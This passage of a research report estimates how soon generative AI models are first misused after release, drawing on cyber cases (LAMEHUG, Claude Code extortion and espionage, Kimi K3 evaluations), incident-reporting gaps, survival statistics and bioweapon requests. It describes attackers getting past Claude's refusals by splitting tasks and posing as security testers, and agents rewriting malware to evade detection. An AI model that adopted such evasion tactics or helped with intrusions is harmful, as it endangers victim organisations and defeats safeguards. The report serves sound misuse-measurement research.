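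It is debatable whether any of this was misuse. Check Point Research reported no victims. USDoD's script had errors and could have served an honest purpose, although he was also known for selling stolen databases and access to companies' networks. The document stealer came from an experienced programmer who seemed to want to show less skilled criminals what ChatGPT could do. His program worked as he claimed, so it went well beyond the talk about GPT-2 that OpenAI saw in 2019. The 29 days are best read as the time criminals took to start making tools with ChatGPT, and nobody knows when one of those tools first harmed someone.

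On 19 December, two days before USDoD's post, security researchers Ben-Moshe, Gekker and Cohen (2022) showed in *OpwnAI* that OpenAI's models could produce the parts of a complete attack, beginning with a deceptive email. This was a proof of concept, but counting it as misuse would hardly change the lag in this case.

### WormGPT and LAMEHUG

ChatGPT refused many openly malicious requests, which left a market for a chatbot that would comply. In mid-2023 a seller on a criminal forum offered subscriptions to WormGPT, which he advertised for writing malicious code and deceptive emails. The security company SlashNext described it that July, about 25 months after the release of GPT-J, the open-weight model it was reportedly built on.

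The claim that WormGPT was built on GPT-J comes from its seller. Customers used WormGPT as a hosted service and could not inspect its weights, so they had no easy way to check. Even if the claim is true, the 25 months between GPT-J's release and WormGPT are a poor measure of how quickly people misuse an open-weight model. Yannic Kilcher had already used GPT-J to flood 4chan with abuse about a year after its release. The longer wait for a criminal product probably had more to do with demand, since criminals had only recently learned from ChatGPT what a chatbot could do for them.

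A firmer case comes from Ukraine, where in July 2025 attackers used a compromised email account to send government officials a malicious attachment that seemed to come from a ministry. CERT-UA's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), a notice from Ukraine's national computer emergency team, names the program in the attachment LAMEHUG and links the attack with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group that Russian intelligence controls.

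LAMEHUG contained descriptions of tasks in ordinary language. On a victim's computer, it sent these descriptions to a language model and ran the commands the model returned, which gathered information about the machine and copied documents. A programmer could have written such simple commands into LAMEHUG directly, so the model probably added little to the harm.

Investigators could identify the model because LAMEHUG had to request it by name from Hugging Face. It was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight code model from Alibaba. MITRE, an American non-profit that maintains a catalogue of attack methods, also names this model. The request is much better evidence than a seller's claim or the style of a piece of code, but it exists only because the attackers made the malware call the model. If they had only used Qwen to write the malware, the finished file would probably have held no trace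 of the model.

Willison (2024) wrote about the model on 12 November 2024. Qwen, the Alibaba team that made it, had released two smaller versions earlier. CERT-UA received reports of the emails on 10 July 2025, according to The Hacker News (2025). The first misuse therefore took at most 240 days for this version of the model, and somewhat longer for the family. CERT-UA issued its first public notice about a week after receiving the reports, on 17 July, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “LameHug” Malware Deploys AI-Generated Commands*.

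The attackers used a copy of Qwen on someone else's servers, although anyone could have downloaded its weights and run them privately. A 32-billion-parameter model is too large to hide in an email attachment or run on an ordinary office computer. Calling a hosted copy avoided that problem but also revealed the model's name to investigators.

### Claude Code

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released a preview of Claude Code on 24 February 2025 (Willison, 2025, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*). Claude Code is an agent for programmers that can run the programs it writes, check the results and try again.

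That August, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) described a criminal who had used Claude Code to steal data and threaten to publish it unless the victims paid. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services. Claude Code searched for vulnerable systems, helped to break into them and chose which data to copy. It then analysed the victims' finances to set ransom demands, which ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000, and wrote the ransom notes. The campaign was under way by that summer, at most about six months after Claude Code's release.

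In mid-September Anthropic noticed a second campaign, which it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) disclosed the campaign on 13 November. The group had tried to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. To get past Claude's refusals, the attackers split the work into harmless-looking tasks and told the model that it was testing defences for a security firm.

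The two campaigns differed in how much the people did. Anthropic describes the extortionist as directing the work, while the spies left 80 to 90 percent of theirs to the model and made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. That percentage is hard to interpret, because choosing a target is one decision and scanning a network can take thousands of steps. Still, the model was clearly doing more than giving advice. It also made mistakes that an experienced intruder would not, such as inventing passwords and presenting public information as a secret discovery.

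Other attackers had used Claude earlier. By 17 January 2025, before Claude Code existed, a British seller was advertising ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The seller apparently could not have written it without Claude. Another group, probably Chinese, had used Claude for advice and programming throughout a nine-month campaign against Vietnamese telecommunications companies and government databases. Anthropic described that campaign in August 2025, so it must have begun by November 2024. In both cases Claude mainly helped people who carried out or sold the attacks themselves, and at least seven months passed before the misuse was reported.

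Samples of one Russian-speaking developer's malware appeared on VirusTotal, a website that scans suspicious files, within two hours of Claude writing the code. Anthropic took this as a possible sign that the malware was already in use, but malware developers also upload files to such sites to check whether antivirus programs detect them.

| Case | Lag from release | The model's role | How investigators linked the model to the case |
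|---|---|---|---|
| Forum posts, December 2022 | 29 days from ChatGPT, or 21 if USDoD used it | Wrote programs | The posters' own words |
| WormGPT | About 25 months from GPT-J, to the first report | Wrote programs and emails | The seller's reported claim |
| LAMEHUG | At most 240 days from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Supplied commands during the attack | The model's name in the malware |
| Extortion campaign | At most about six months from Claude Code | Carried out much of the attack | Anthropic's records |
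| Espionage campaign | About 200 days from Claude Code, to detection | Carried out most of the attack | Anthropic's records |

ChatGPT could not run an intrusion in December 2022 because it could only reply with text. Running one required an agent built around a more capable model. This kind of misuse was therefore barely possible for most of the more than two and a half years between ChatGPT's release and the extortion campaign, much like the two years between pix2pix and DeepNude. The time since Claude Code's release is a better measure of how long attackers took to adopt a tool that could carry out an intrusion.

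### Agents in 2026

A few spectacular cases are a poor guide to what attackers usually ask models to do. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 had used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 had used it to move between computers inside a victim's network, which is typical of an attack in progress. Four in five accounts had used Claude Code, so most of these users had an agent that could act on a network, but they used it mainly to prepare attacks.

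Misuse seems to have shifted towards carrying out attacks. Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score, and the share at medium risk or above rose from 33.5 percent in the first six months to 56.1 percent in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may account for some of the rise. The score adds up a person's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm, so an account could score fairly high without having attacked anyone. But the requests changed too. Anthropic saw 12 percent fewer instances of people developing tools, and 8.9 percent more of people looking for user accounts on a system, which usually means they are already inside it.

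By the summer of 2026 Anthropic had many more examples of agents at work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes operations that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In a majority of them, Claude carried out or coordinated attacks. Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable, so they may not be typical of misuse, but they involved very different kinds of attacker:

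- A lone French-speaking activist went after 42 political parties, media outlets and related organisations in Europe, and got into at least 14.
- A Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. When a security product recognised its malware, its agents rewrote the program until the product no longer did.
- Criminals with suspected links to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, went from one stolen password-like token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

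Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* reports that researchers at Gambit Security found a suspected ransomware operator had used Claude Code during break-ins at six organisations, including an Australian energy utility, in late June 2026.

People still chose the targets and decided how to make money from the results. An agent's independence is also a poor measure of the damage. Anthropic points out that a person directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins.

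None of these operations shows how soon after release a new model was misused. Anthropic says the attackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but each name covers several versions with different release dates. By August 2026 it had found no malicious cyber activity on its more capable Fable and Mythos models, so their lags are censored at that date. Those models had stronger safeguards against such use, and attackers were already doing a great deal with the older ones.

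A Russian-speaking extortionist attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to gain access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Every attempt failed. If one had succeeded, the theft would have counted as a release in the sense used here, and the first misuse could have followed the same day.

Theft also makes it harder to know who used which model. The French-speaking activist worked for a month using only API keys (credentials that let a program use a model) stolen from paying customers, so the service's logs would have linked his requests to their accounts. Another group sold what it called cheap access to Claude, but secretly sent buyers' requests to a different model and stole the buyers' login details. An attacker who bought that access could have honestly named the wrong model in a confession.

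In some attacks there may be no single model to name. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes a decoy that the security company Symantec set up to look like an unprotected AI service. That summer an attack program contacted the decoy and sent it a full set of instructions for finding targets, stealing data and installing software that mines cryptocurrency. The program was designed to use whichever exposed model it came across, for up to 100,000 steps without a person's approval. The decoy did not carry out the instructions, so Symantec saw only an attempted attack. An investigator who found only the victim of such a program could not measure the time between a model's release and its misuse, because the program might have switched models several times during the attack.

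The number of newly disclosed software flaws also surged in autumn 2026, as defenders increasingly used AI to search for them. Finding a flaw is misuse only when the aim is to attack, so this count includes a great deal of honest research and leaves out flaws that attackers keep to themselves. Anthropic describes a group in the Chinese province of Hunan, at least two of them undergraduates, whose agents found more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in network equipment in one month. The group kept the attack methods that worked for its own use and tried some on equipment belonging to foreign governments.

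### Kimi K3 and other open-weight models

Open-weight models appeal to attackers refused by hosted services. OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), dated 30 July, describes a hacker who used a DeepSeek model to run an agent because Western companies' models had refused to help. The entry's opening lines credit the AI with breaking into systems and taking data, but its longer explanation says that the agent's attacks failed because it could not get past the login checks, and that the hacker then succeeded by hand with conventional methods. The entry does not name the version of DeepSeek, so it does not establish how long after the model's release the attack took place.

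Better dates are available for Kimi K3. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released it as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. Two government bodies that test models, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), assessed it after the hosted release. They published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before the weights were due.

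One test gave AI models 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside Google's Chrome browser, and measured how far they got towards a working attack on each. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, ahead of the 24 percent for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model for such work. The top American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The most capable models achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, for 20 of the flaws on average, while Kimi K3 achieved it for none.

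In the other test, the model had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it a way in. TechInformed notes that the simulated network had no defenders to interrupt the model and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result does not show how often it would succeed against a real company.

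For an attacker, Kimi K3 was probably closer to its American rivals than these scores suggest. The two institutes tested the American models with safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot do. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The Decoder reported that the British institute warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" from open models, even though they trail the closed ones.

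Moonshot published the weights as promised, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. The licence restricts some large commercial users, but a criminal would have little reason to obey it. No attack using Kimi K3 was publicly known by 5 December 2026, so it is a censored case, with a minimum lag of 142 days from the hosted release and about 131 days from the release of the weights.

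The lack of reports is weak evidence that nobody has misused Kimi K3. LAMEHUG came to light because officials reported suspicious emails and the malware contained the name of the model it used. If someone ran Kimi K3 on rented machines and let it attack from there, neither Moonshot nor the victim would have a clear sign of which model was responsible. The four and a half months since Kimi K3's release are also shorter than the 240 days between the release of the Qwen model and the first reports of LAMEHUG.

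Moonshot was more cautious with its next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro. When it announced the model on 24 October, it said it had removed cyber-related material from the training (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). On the company's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without the precautions. K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor, so the filtering held back only part of the improvement between versions. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 4 November, eleven days after the announcement. It had allowed the same interval for Kimi K3, about half the time between ChatGPT's release and USDoD's post.

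## How long is the typical lag, and how sure can we be?

Twelve of the releases in the preceding sections have a known misuse with a usable date. Their median time to first misuse is about 40 days, halfway between ChatGPT's 29 and StyleGAN's 52. This median covers only releases whose misuse was discovered, so it is a poor guide to a model picked at random.

The table gives the earliest known case of each kind of misuse, so some releases appear more than once. Lags are in days unless stated otherwise, and "≤" marks an upper limit.

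| Release | Access | Kind of misuse | First misuse | First report | Link between model and misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepNude, June 2019 | Application | Sexual: fake nudes | ≤3, presumed | 3 | Strong: it had no other use |
| ElevenLabs, January 2023 | Hosted | Hateful: cloned celebrity voices | 6 | 7 | Fairly strong: the company admitted misuse |
| Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | Weights for researchers, then a leak | Sexual: celebrity nudes | 7 | ≤14 | Strong, but the date is weak |
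| FakeApp, January 2018 | Application | Sexual: face-swapped videos | ≤23 | ≤23 | Strong: reported at the time |
| Wan 2.x, February 2025 | Weights | Sexual: fakes on 4chan | ≤11 months | Over 12 months | Moderate: a detector |
| GPT-J, June 2021 | Weights | Hateful: posts on 4chan | About 12 months | About 12 months | Strong: the culprit's own account |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Hosted | Crime: malicious programs | 29 | 37 | Moderate: the posters' own words |
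| StyleGAN, February 2019 | Weights | False persona: Katie Jones | 25–52 | 129 | Weak: timing and flaws in the picture |
| ChatGPT | Hosted | Fraud: stories sold as human work | ≤82 | ≤82 | Weak: timing |
| GPT-3, June 2020 | App built on the API | False persona: Reddit bot | About 110 | 118 | Strong: the app's developer confirmed it |
| Claude Code, February 2025 | Hosted | Crime: data extortion | ≤6 months | About 6 months | Strong: Anthropic's records |
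| Claude Code | Hosted | Campaign: espionage | About 200 | 262 | Strong: Anthropic's records |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, November 2024 | Weights, run on someone else's servers | Campaign: espionage in Ukraine | ≤240 | 247 | Strong: the model's name in the malware |
| StyleGAN | Weights | Campaign: The BL's fake profiles | 281–312 | 312 | Moderate: possibly another GAN |
| ElevenLabs | Hosted | Campaign: Biden robocall | 363 | 364 | Very strong: confession and account record |
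| ChatGPT | Hosted | Campaign: influence operations | ≤18 months | 18 months | Strong: OpenAI's records |
| VibeVoice, August 2025 | Weights | Unknown | ≤10 | ≤11 | Strong, but the misuse is only probable |
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Weights, in stages | None found | Over about 9 months | – | – |
| DALL·E 2, April 2022 | Hosted | None at scale | Over 4 months | – | – |
| Voice Engine, March 2024 | Selected partners | None found | Over 20 months | – | – |
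| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Hosted, then weights | None found | Over 142 | – | – |

The lag figures exclude WormGPT because the only evidence linking it to GPT-J is its seller's reported claim. They also exclude the surveillance tool with a reference to Llama 3.1, since nobody knows whether anyone ran it. Wan's lag is measured from the release of its weights on 25 February 2025, not from its technical report the following month.

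### Does the lag depend on the kind of misuse?

The cases suggest that sexual and hateful content appears within days of release, fraud and false personas within weeks or months, and organised campaigns after months or years. The rough median lags are 15 days for sexual and hateful content, 82 days for crime, fraud and false personas, and 312 days for campaigns, if we treat upper limits as exact and take the later end of each range.

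These medians rest on only five or six cases each, and their order could just reflect which models happen to be in each group. Comparing misuses of the same model is fairer. Four releases appear both among the campaigns and in an earlier group, and in all four the campaign came last. Two of these comparisons are weak, though. The extortion and the spying carried out with Claude Code came to light within a few months of each other, so their order may mean nothing. The gap for ElevenLabs would almost disappear if someone used its software to make the doctored Biden video of early 2023.

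A bigger problem is that propaganda campaigns are harder to find, because propagandists hide what they are doing. Journalists could see the celebrity nudes and racist clips almost at once because they were on public forums. ChatGPT's 18-month lag mostly reflects when OpenAI began publishing such cases, and people may have used it for propaganda in its first week. The BL is the best evidence of a real delay, because its operators were still using stock photographs nine months after StyleGAN's release.

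GPT-J is a slower exception, since hateful posts made with it took about a year to appear. As with GPT-2, trolls probably had little use for a text model, whereas the four fast cases all involve pictures or voices. Wan's eleven months are a weaker exception, because that is only when researchers began collecting posts. A lag of a few days is therefore well supported for sexual images and cloned voices, but not for hateful text.

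### What keeps misuse out of the record

A case gets into the table only if someone noticed the misuse, dated it and connected it to a model. Even the operator of a hosted service can miss much of the misuse. In April 2026 Anthropic found that a Chinese studio was running more than 20 dating apps in which about three-quarters of the profiles were Claude posing as a person. Over two weeks the fake profiles sent roughly 2.36 million messages, and at least 25,000 people talked to them. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and neither the deception nor the charges to users were visible in any single conversation.

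Someone who confesses to a misuse can also name the wrong model by mistake. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in one ten-day period and presented the answers as Kimi's. Someone who used Kimi for fraud then might honestly blame Kimi when the answers came from Claude.

Covert actors come to light later than others. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which summarises the 2025 investigations of Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, gives a median of 14 days between intrusion and detection, but 122 days for espionage. If spies had used Kimi K3 to break into a network on 27 July 2026, when Moonshot was due to publish the weights, the victim would have noticed around 26 November at that median, and a public report would probably have come later still. Companies typically keep their logs for 90 days, but Kutscher describes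 intruders who stayed for nearly 400, so an investigator may find the intrusion but not its first day.

Incident databases have the same gaps because they depend on the press. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that journalists prefer surprising or controversial stories, and that only a very small fraction of the incidents they report reach the AI Incident Database, almost all from English-language media. Allmendinger and colleagues acknowledge a similar bias towards large English-speaking companies. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) notes that databases also record sudden events better than harm that builds up gradually.

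Gaps in reporting also change over time. Growing public interest in AI produces more reports, but a misuse that made headlines in 2023 may be too ordinary for a journalist to cover in 2026. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) treats the growing under-reporting as probably the much stronger effect. If so, lags for recent models will look too long, because their first misuses will often have gone unreported.

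Database labels can be misleading too. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* covers the Stable Diffusion celebrity nudes, but an automatic classifier filed it under "Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation". Comparing kinds of misuse by these labels would therefore count one of the fastest cases of sexual misuse as fraud. OECD's *AI Voice Cloning Tool Misused for Deepfake Hate Speech and Fraud*, a machine-written entry about the ElevenLabs clips, says the misuse enabled fraud but describes no instance of it.

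Raw counts of incidents are even less reliable than the dates, because they depend on how often people report harm and how many people use AI, as well as how often each use causes harm (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, 2026). The researchers searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, each about one person, and twelve for 2025, which together represented between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations. Most of the increase came from a few entries that summarised large numbers of cases. Three of the twelve described safety tests, which are proofs of concept in this report's terms.

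Mandatory reporting would help, but there is little of it. Mengesha and colleagues found that the EU requires developers of certain systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, who don't have to publish the reports. California's law covers only the largest developers and the most serious events.

### Adding releases with no known misuse

Except in the last four rows, every release is in the table because someone misused it, or probably did. A fairer sample would start from a list made before anyone looked for misuse, such as the well-known text models released for download between 2019 and 2022. It would include Salesforce's CTRL, Meta's OPT, BigScience's BLOOM, and Grover, which researchers built to study machine-written fake news. If a proper search found no misuse of these four, they would be censored cases. We only assume that result here, to work out how much such releases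 could change the estimate.

Leaving out censored releases makes the typical lag look too short. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use to estimate survival times, includes each release for as long as someone was watching it. The estimated share of releases still free of misuse starts at 1. Each time a release is first misused, we multiply that share by (*n* − 1)/*n*, where *n* is the number of releases that were still being watched and free of misuse just before. A censored release counts towards *n* until observation ends, then drops out without changing the share.

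The table below covers the twelve misused releases, the four censored ones and the four text models. Its figures rest on the assumption that someone watched each text model for slightly more than a year and found no misuse.

| Day | Event | *n* just before | Share with no known misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 110 | Eight first misuses, from DeepNude to GPT-3 | 20, falling to 13 | 12/20 = 0.60 |
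| About 120 to 142 | Observation ends for DALL·E 2 and Kimi K3 | 12, then 11 | 0.60 |
| About 180 | First misuse of Claude Code | 10 | 0.60 × 9/10 = 0.54 |
| 240 | First misuse of Qwen2.5-Coder | 9 | 0.54 × 8/9 = 0.48 |
| About 265 | Observation ends for GPT-2 | 8 | 0.48 |
| About 335 | First misuse of Wan | 7 | 0.48 × 6/7 = 0.41 |
| About 365 | First misuse of GPT-J | 6 | 0.41 × 5/6 = 0.34 |

The median is day 240, when the share first falls to one half or lower. Without the four text models, the same method gives 110 days, and the median among misused releases alone was about 40 days. The estimate therefore depends heavily on releases that hardly anyone has studied.

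After a year, 34 percent of the releases have no known misuse, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 11 to 57 percent. That range is too narrow because it accounts only for random sampling error, and these releases are not a random sample.

Kaplan–Meier also assumes that, after observation of a censored release ended, people were as likely to misuse it as the releases still under observation. That is doubtful for DALL·E 2, since people who wanted sexual images could switch to Stable Diffusion. The calculation treats upper limits such as Qwen's 240 days as exact lags, which makes the estimated lag too long.

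### The number of users and the meaning of silence

Some releases may have short lags simply because they had many users. Suppose *N* people use a model and each starts new misuses at a constant rate *r*, independently of the others. Together they start new misuses at a rate of *Nr*, so the average wait for the first is 1/(*Nr*).

If the misuse rate *r* is one per 100,000 user-months, the first misuse in a test with 1,000 users would take an average of 100 months to appear. With a million users it would take about three days, even though each user is no more likely to misuse the model. The chance of at least one misuse among *N* users within *t* months is 1 − *e*^(−*Nrt*), so a three-month test with 1,000 users has only a 3 percent chance of containing one, which limits what a staged release can reveal. The difference in user numbers may partly explain why people misused ElevenLabs within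 six days while OpenAI's few Voice Engine partners have no known misuse.

Detection has a similar effect. If only a share *d* of misuses comes to light, the average wait for the first known one is 1/(*dNr*). Suppose people start making celebrity nudes and propaganda at the same rate, but outsiders notice half of the nudes and only 1 percent of the propaganda. The first known propaganda case will then take 50 times as long on average, or about a year if the first known nudes take a week. Differences in detection alone could produce much of the pattern in the cases.

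Real use is less regular than this. The rate *r* can jump when someone releases an easy-to-use application, and people who want to misuse a model may be among the first to try it. For downloadable models, *N* is usually unknown.

The same reasoning gives an upper limit on how often misuse could be occurring when none has been detected. Suppose misuses occur at an average rate of λ a month and outsiders detect a share *d* of them. The chance of detecting none in *T* months is *e*^(−*d*λ*T*), which falls to 5 percent when *d*λ*T* is about 3. So if outsiders detect none in *T* months, λ is at most about 3/(*dT*) at 95 percent confidence.

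| Release and length of silence | Most misuses a month if outsiders detect all | If they detect one in five | If they detect one in a hundred |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 months | 0.33 | 1.7 | 33 |
| Kimi K3, 4.7 months | 0.64 | 3.2 | 64 |

OpenAI saw no strong evidence of GPT-2 misuse for nine months. That is compatible with one misuse every three months, or with about one a day if nearly all of them went unnoticed. The chance that a given misuse is noticed, *d*, depends on who the misusers are. Trolls usually want an audience, so *d* may be fairly high for them, but it could be well under one in a hundred for intelligence services. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, which seems sensible for covert misuse.

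### Did cybercrime rise when ChatGPT came out?

Another approach is to look for a rise in crime as a whole instead of individual cases. *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime* (Luu and Samuel, 2025) does this with public reports. About 464 million came from AbuseIPDB, where system administrators report internet addresses for attacks, spam and other abuse, and 281,115 came from Chainabuse, which collects reports of cryptocurrency scams.

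They used an interrupted time series, which fits one straight line to the weekly counts before an event and another to those after it:

*Y* = β₀ + β₁ × (weeks since the start) + β₂ × (0 before the event, 1 after) + β₃ × (weeks since the event)

Here *Y* is the number of reports in a week, and the event is ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. β₁ is the trend before the release, β₂ is the sudden jump, and β₃ is the change in the trend afterwards.

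| | AbuseIPDB | Chainabuse |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2022 to October 2023 | January 2021 to October 2023 |
| Trend before ChatGPT, per week | +14,110 | +4.2 |
| Jump at the release | +1,120,000 | +722 |
| 95% interval for the jump | 625,000 to 1,610,000 | 416 to 1,028 |
| Change in trend afterwards, per week | −16,670 | +10.2 |

The jumps are about 24 percent for AbuseIPDB and 76 percent for Chainabuse, relative to their earlier trend lines. They are too large to be random weekly variation, but they are also so large and sudden that it is doubtful ChatGPT caused them. Three weeks after the release, the criminals Check Point Research found were only starting to share small programs they had made with OpenAI's tools.

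With this method, a rise some weeks before or after the chosen date can look like a jump on that date. The bankruptcy of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, 19 days before ChatGPT's release, could have both led to new scams and made customers more careful. AbuseIPDB's numbers can also rise because more administrators start reporting. AI Dungeon players had been paying to use GPT-3 since 2020, although Luu and Samuel call ChatGPT the first commercial generative model.

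Luu and Samuel also tried a model that accounts for similarity between one week's count and the next, and for cryptocurrency scams they added the price of Bitcoin. Both jumps remained, although the interval for scams widened to 58 to 1,342 a week. The increase in the scam trend after ChatGPT was no longer statistically significant. Neither check tested other dates or a type of crime that ChatGPT could not have helped with.

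Luu and Samuel's study is good evidence that reports of online abuse rose around the end of 2022, but it can't show when ChatGPT was first misused or that ChatGPT caused the rise. They warn that causality "must be interpreted with caution".

Criminals' own conversations are more direct evidence. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026) uses posts collected by the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre to examine how people on underground forums discuss and adopt AI tools. It excludes threads from before ChatGPT's release, so it can't show whether criminals were already using Codex by then.

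### How long do attackers take to exploit software flaws?

Security companies measure a similar lag, from the disclosure of a software flaw to the first attack that exploits it. Their estimates differ widely, even though they have hundreds of dated cases a year.

| Company | What it measures | Latest figure | Earlier figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | Median time from a flaw's publication to known exploitation | 80 days, first half of 2026 | 120 days, 2025 |
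| Rapid7 | Median time to inclusion in a US government list of exploited flaws | 5 days | 8.5 days |
| Rapid7 | Mean time, same infographic | 28.5 days | 61 days |
| Mandiant | Mean time to exploit | −7 days, 2025 | 63 days, 2018 |

The VulnCheck figures come from Garrity's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (2026), and the next two rows from Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic*. Mandiant's latest figure comes from Kutscher, and its 2018 figure from Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Mandiant's mean is negative because attackers often exploit a flaw before the software's maker has released a fix. The closest parallel among generative models is the case of the Reddit user "deepfakes", who misused his program before anyone else had a copy.

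The companies use different lists of flaws and different start and end points. The choice of average matters too. Rapid7's mean is almost six times its median because a few flaws go unattacked for a long time. A few slow cases, such as GPT-J, would likewise heavily affect the mean lag for generative models.

Most published flaws have no known attack. Garrity counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, or 1.4 for every 100 published in the same period. The median of 80 days covers only exploited flaws. A Kaplan–Meier calculation for all published flaws would probably never reach a median, because more than half would remain without a known attack.

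The median may have fallen from 120 days to 80 without attackers becoming faster. The number of published flaws rose 45 percent in six months, so attackers had many more recent flaws to choose from, which would lower the median even if they took just as long to exploit each one. About 200 flaws were exploited within 31 days of publication, close to the 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025. The share exploited by the day of publication fell from about 29 percent in 2025 to 23 percent, about the same as the 23.6 percent in 2024 (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 2026*).

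The same thing could happen with generative models. As developers release more of them each year, a larger share of the misused models will be recent, so the measured lag will shrink even if people's behaviour stays the same.

### Biological misuse

As of 5 December 2026, no publicly known biological attack had involved the use of a generative model, but people had asked models for help. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation into requests from the summer of 2025. Most were about poisons. Specialists who later reviewed the conversations judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". OpenAI banned the users but reportedly did not notify the authorities, and the public learned of the requests about a year later. The requests show interest, but some of the users may only have been curious.

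Anthropic's September 2026 report describes five cases in which scientists used Claude, or tried to, for research that could support biological weapons. One group wanted help with a grant application for work on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. Claude's filters blocked the requests, and the researchers' platform later sent such questions to other companies' models. In another case, Claude took about an hour to draft a whole application about how smallpox-like viruses evade immunity.

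Research of this kind can also lead to vaccines, and Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm, so none of the five cases counts as misuse here. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

The lack of a known attack is only mildly reassuring. ChatGPT had been available for 48 months by the end of November 2026. Even if outsiders would have noticed every attack, the bound of 3/(*dT*) allows an average of up to three attacks every four years, and even one would be terrible if it caused an epidemic. Outsiders might also miss an attack, because, as Anthropic points out, a deliberate release of chikungunya would be hard to distinguish from a natural outbreak.

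The bound also assumes a constant rate, but the models have changed a lot in those four years. Anthropic's tests clearly showed that its older models, including some from 2025, could not give a skilled user meaningful help with dangerous biological research, but it can no longer say that about its current models. If only the last six months are relevant, the same calculation gives an upper bound of one attack every two months.

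## Did people foresee the misuses that appeared?

Researchers have published forecasts of how generative models would be misused since at least 2018, and enough misuse has now happened to check those forecasts. The researchers predicted most of the kinds of deception and hacking that followed, but largely overlooked sexual images, the earliest misuse on record. They were worse at predicting when misuse would start, who would be behind it and how common it would be. This record matters to a developer whose next model might help with a biological attack, because no publicly known biological attack has involved a generative model and the developer has to rely on forecasts.

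### Scoring a forecast

Suppose someone predicts that an intelligence service will flood social media with machine-written posts within a year. Three years later a teenager does it on one forum for fun. The prediction was right about the kind of misuse and wrong about everything else, so it needs four separate scores:

- Kind: has the misuse that the forecast named happened?
- Timing: did it start when the forecast said it would?
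- Actor: did the expected people do it?
- Scale: was there roughly as much of it as the forecast implied?

A forecast without a date gets no score for timing, because it would count as right however long the misuse took to appear. When a forecast predicted covert misuse and none has been found, "no known case" is a fairer score than "wrong", because the misuse may have happened without anyone noticing.

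It also helps to count. Let *h* be the number of predicted misuses that happened, *f* the number predicted with no known case (false alarms), and *m* the number that happened without anyone predicting them (misses). Then:

- precision = *h*/(*h* + *f*), the share of predictions that came true
- recall = *h*/(*h* + *m*), the share of actual misuses that the forecast had named

Neither precision nor recall means much alone, because a forecaster can get perfect precision by predicting only spam, or near-perfect recall by listing every known crime.

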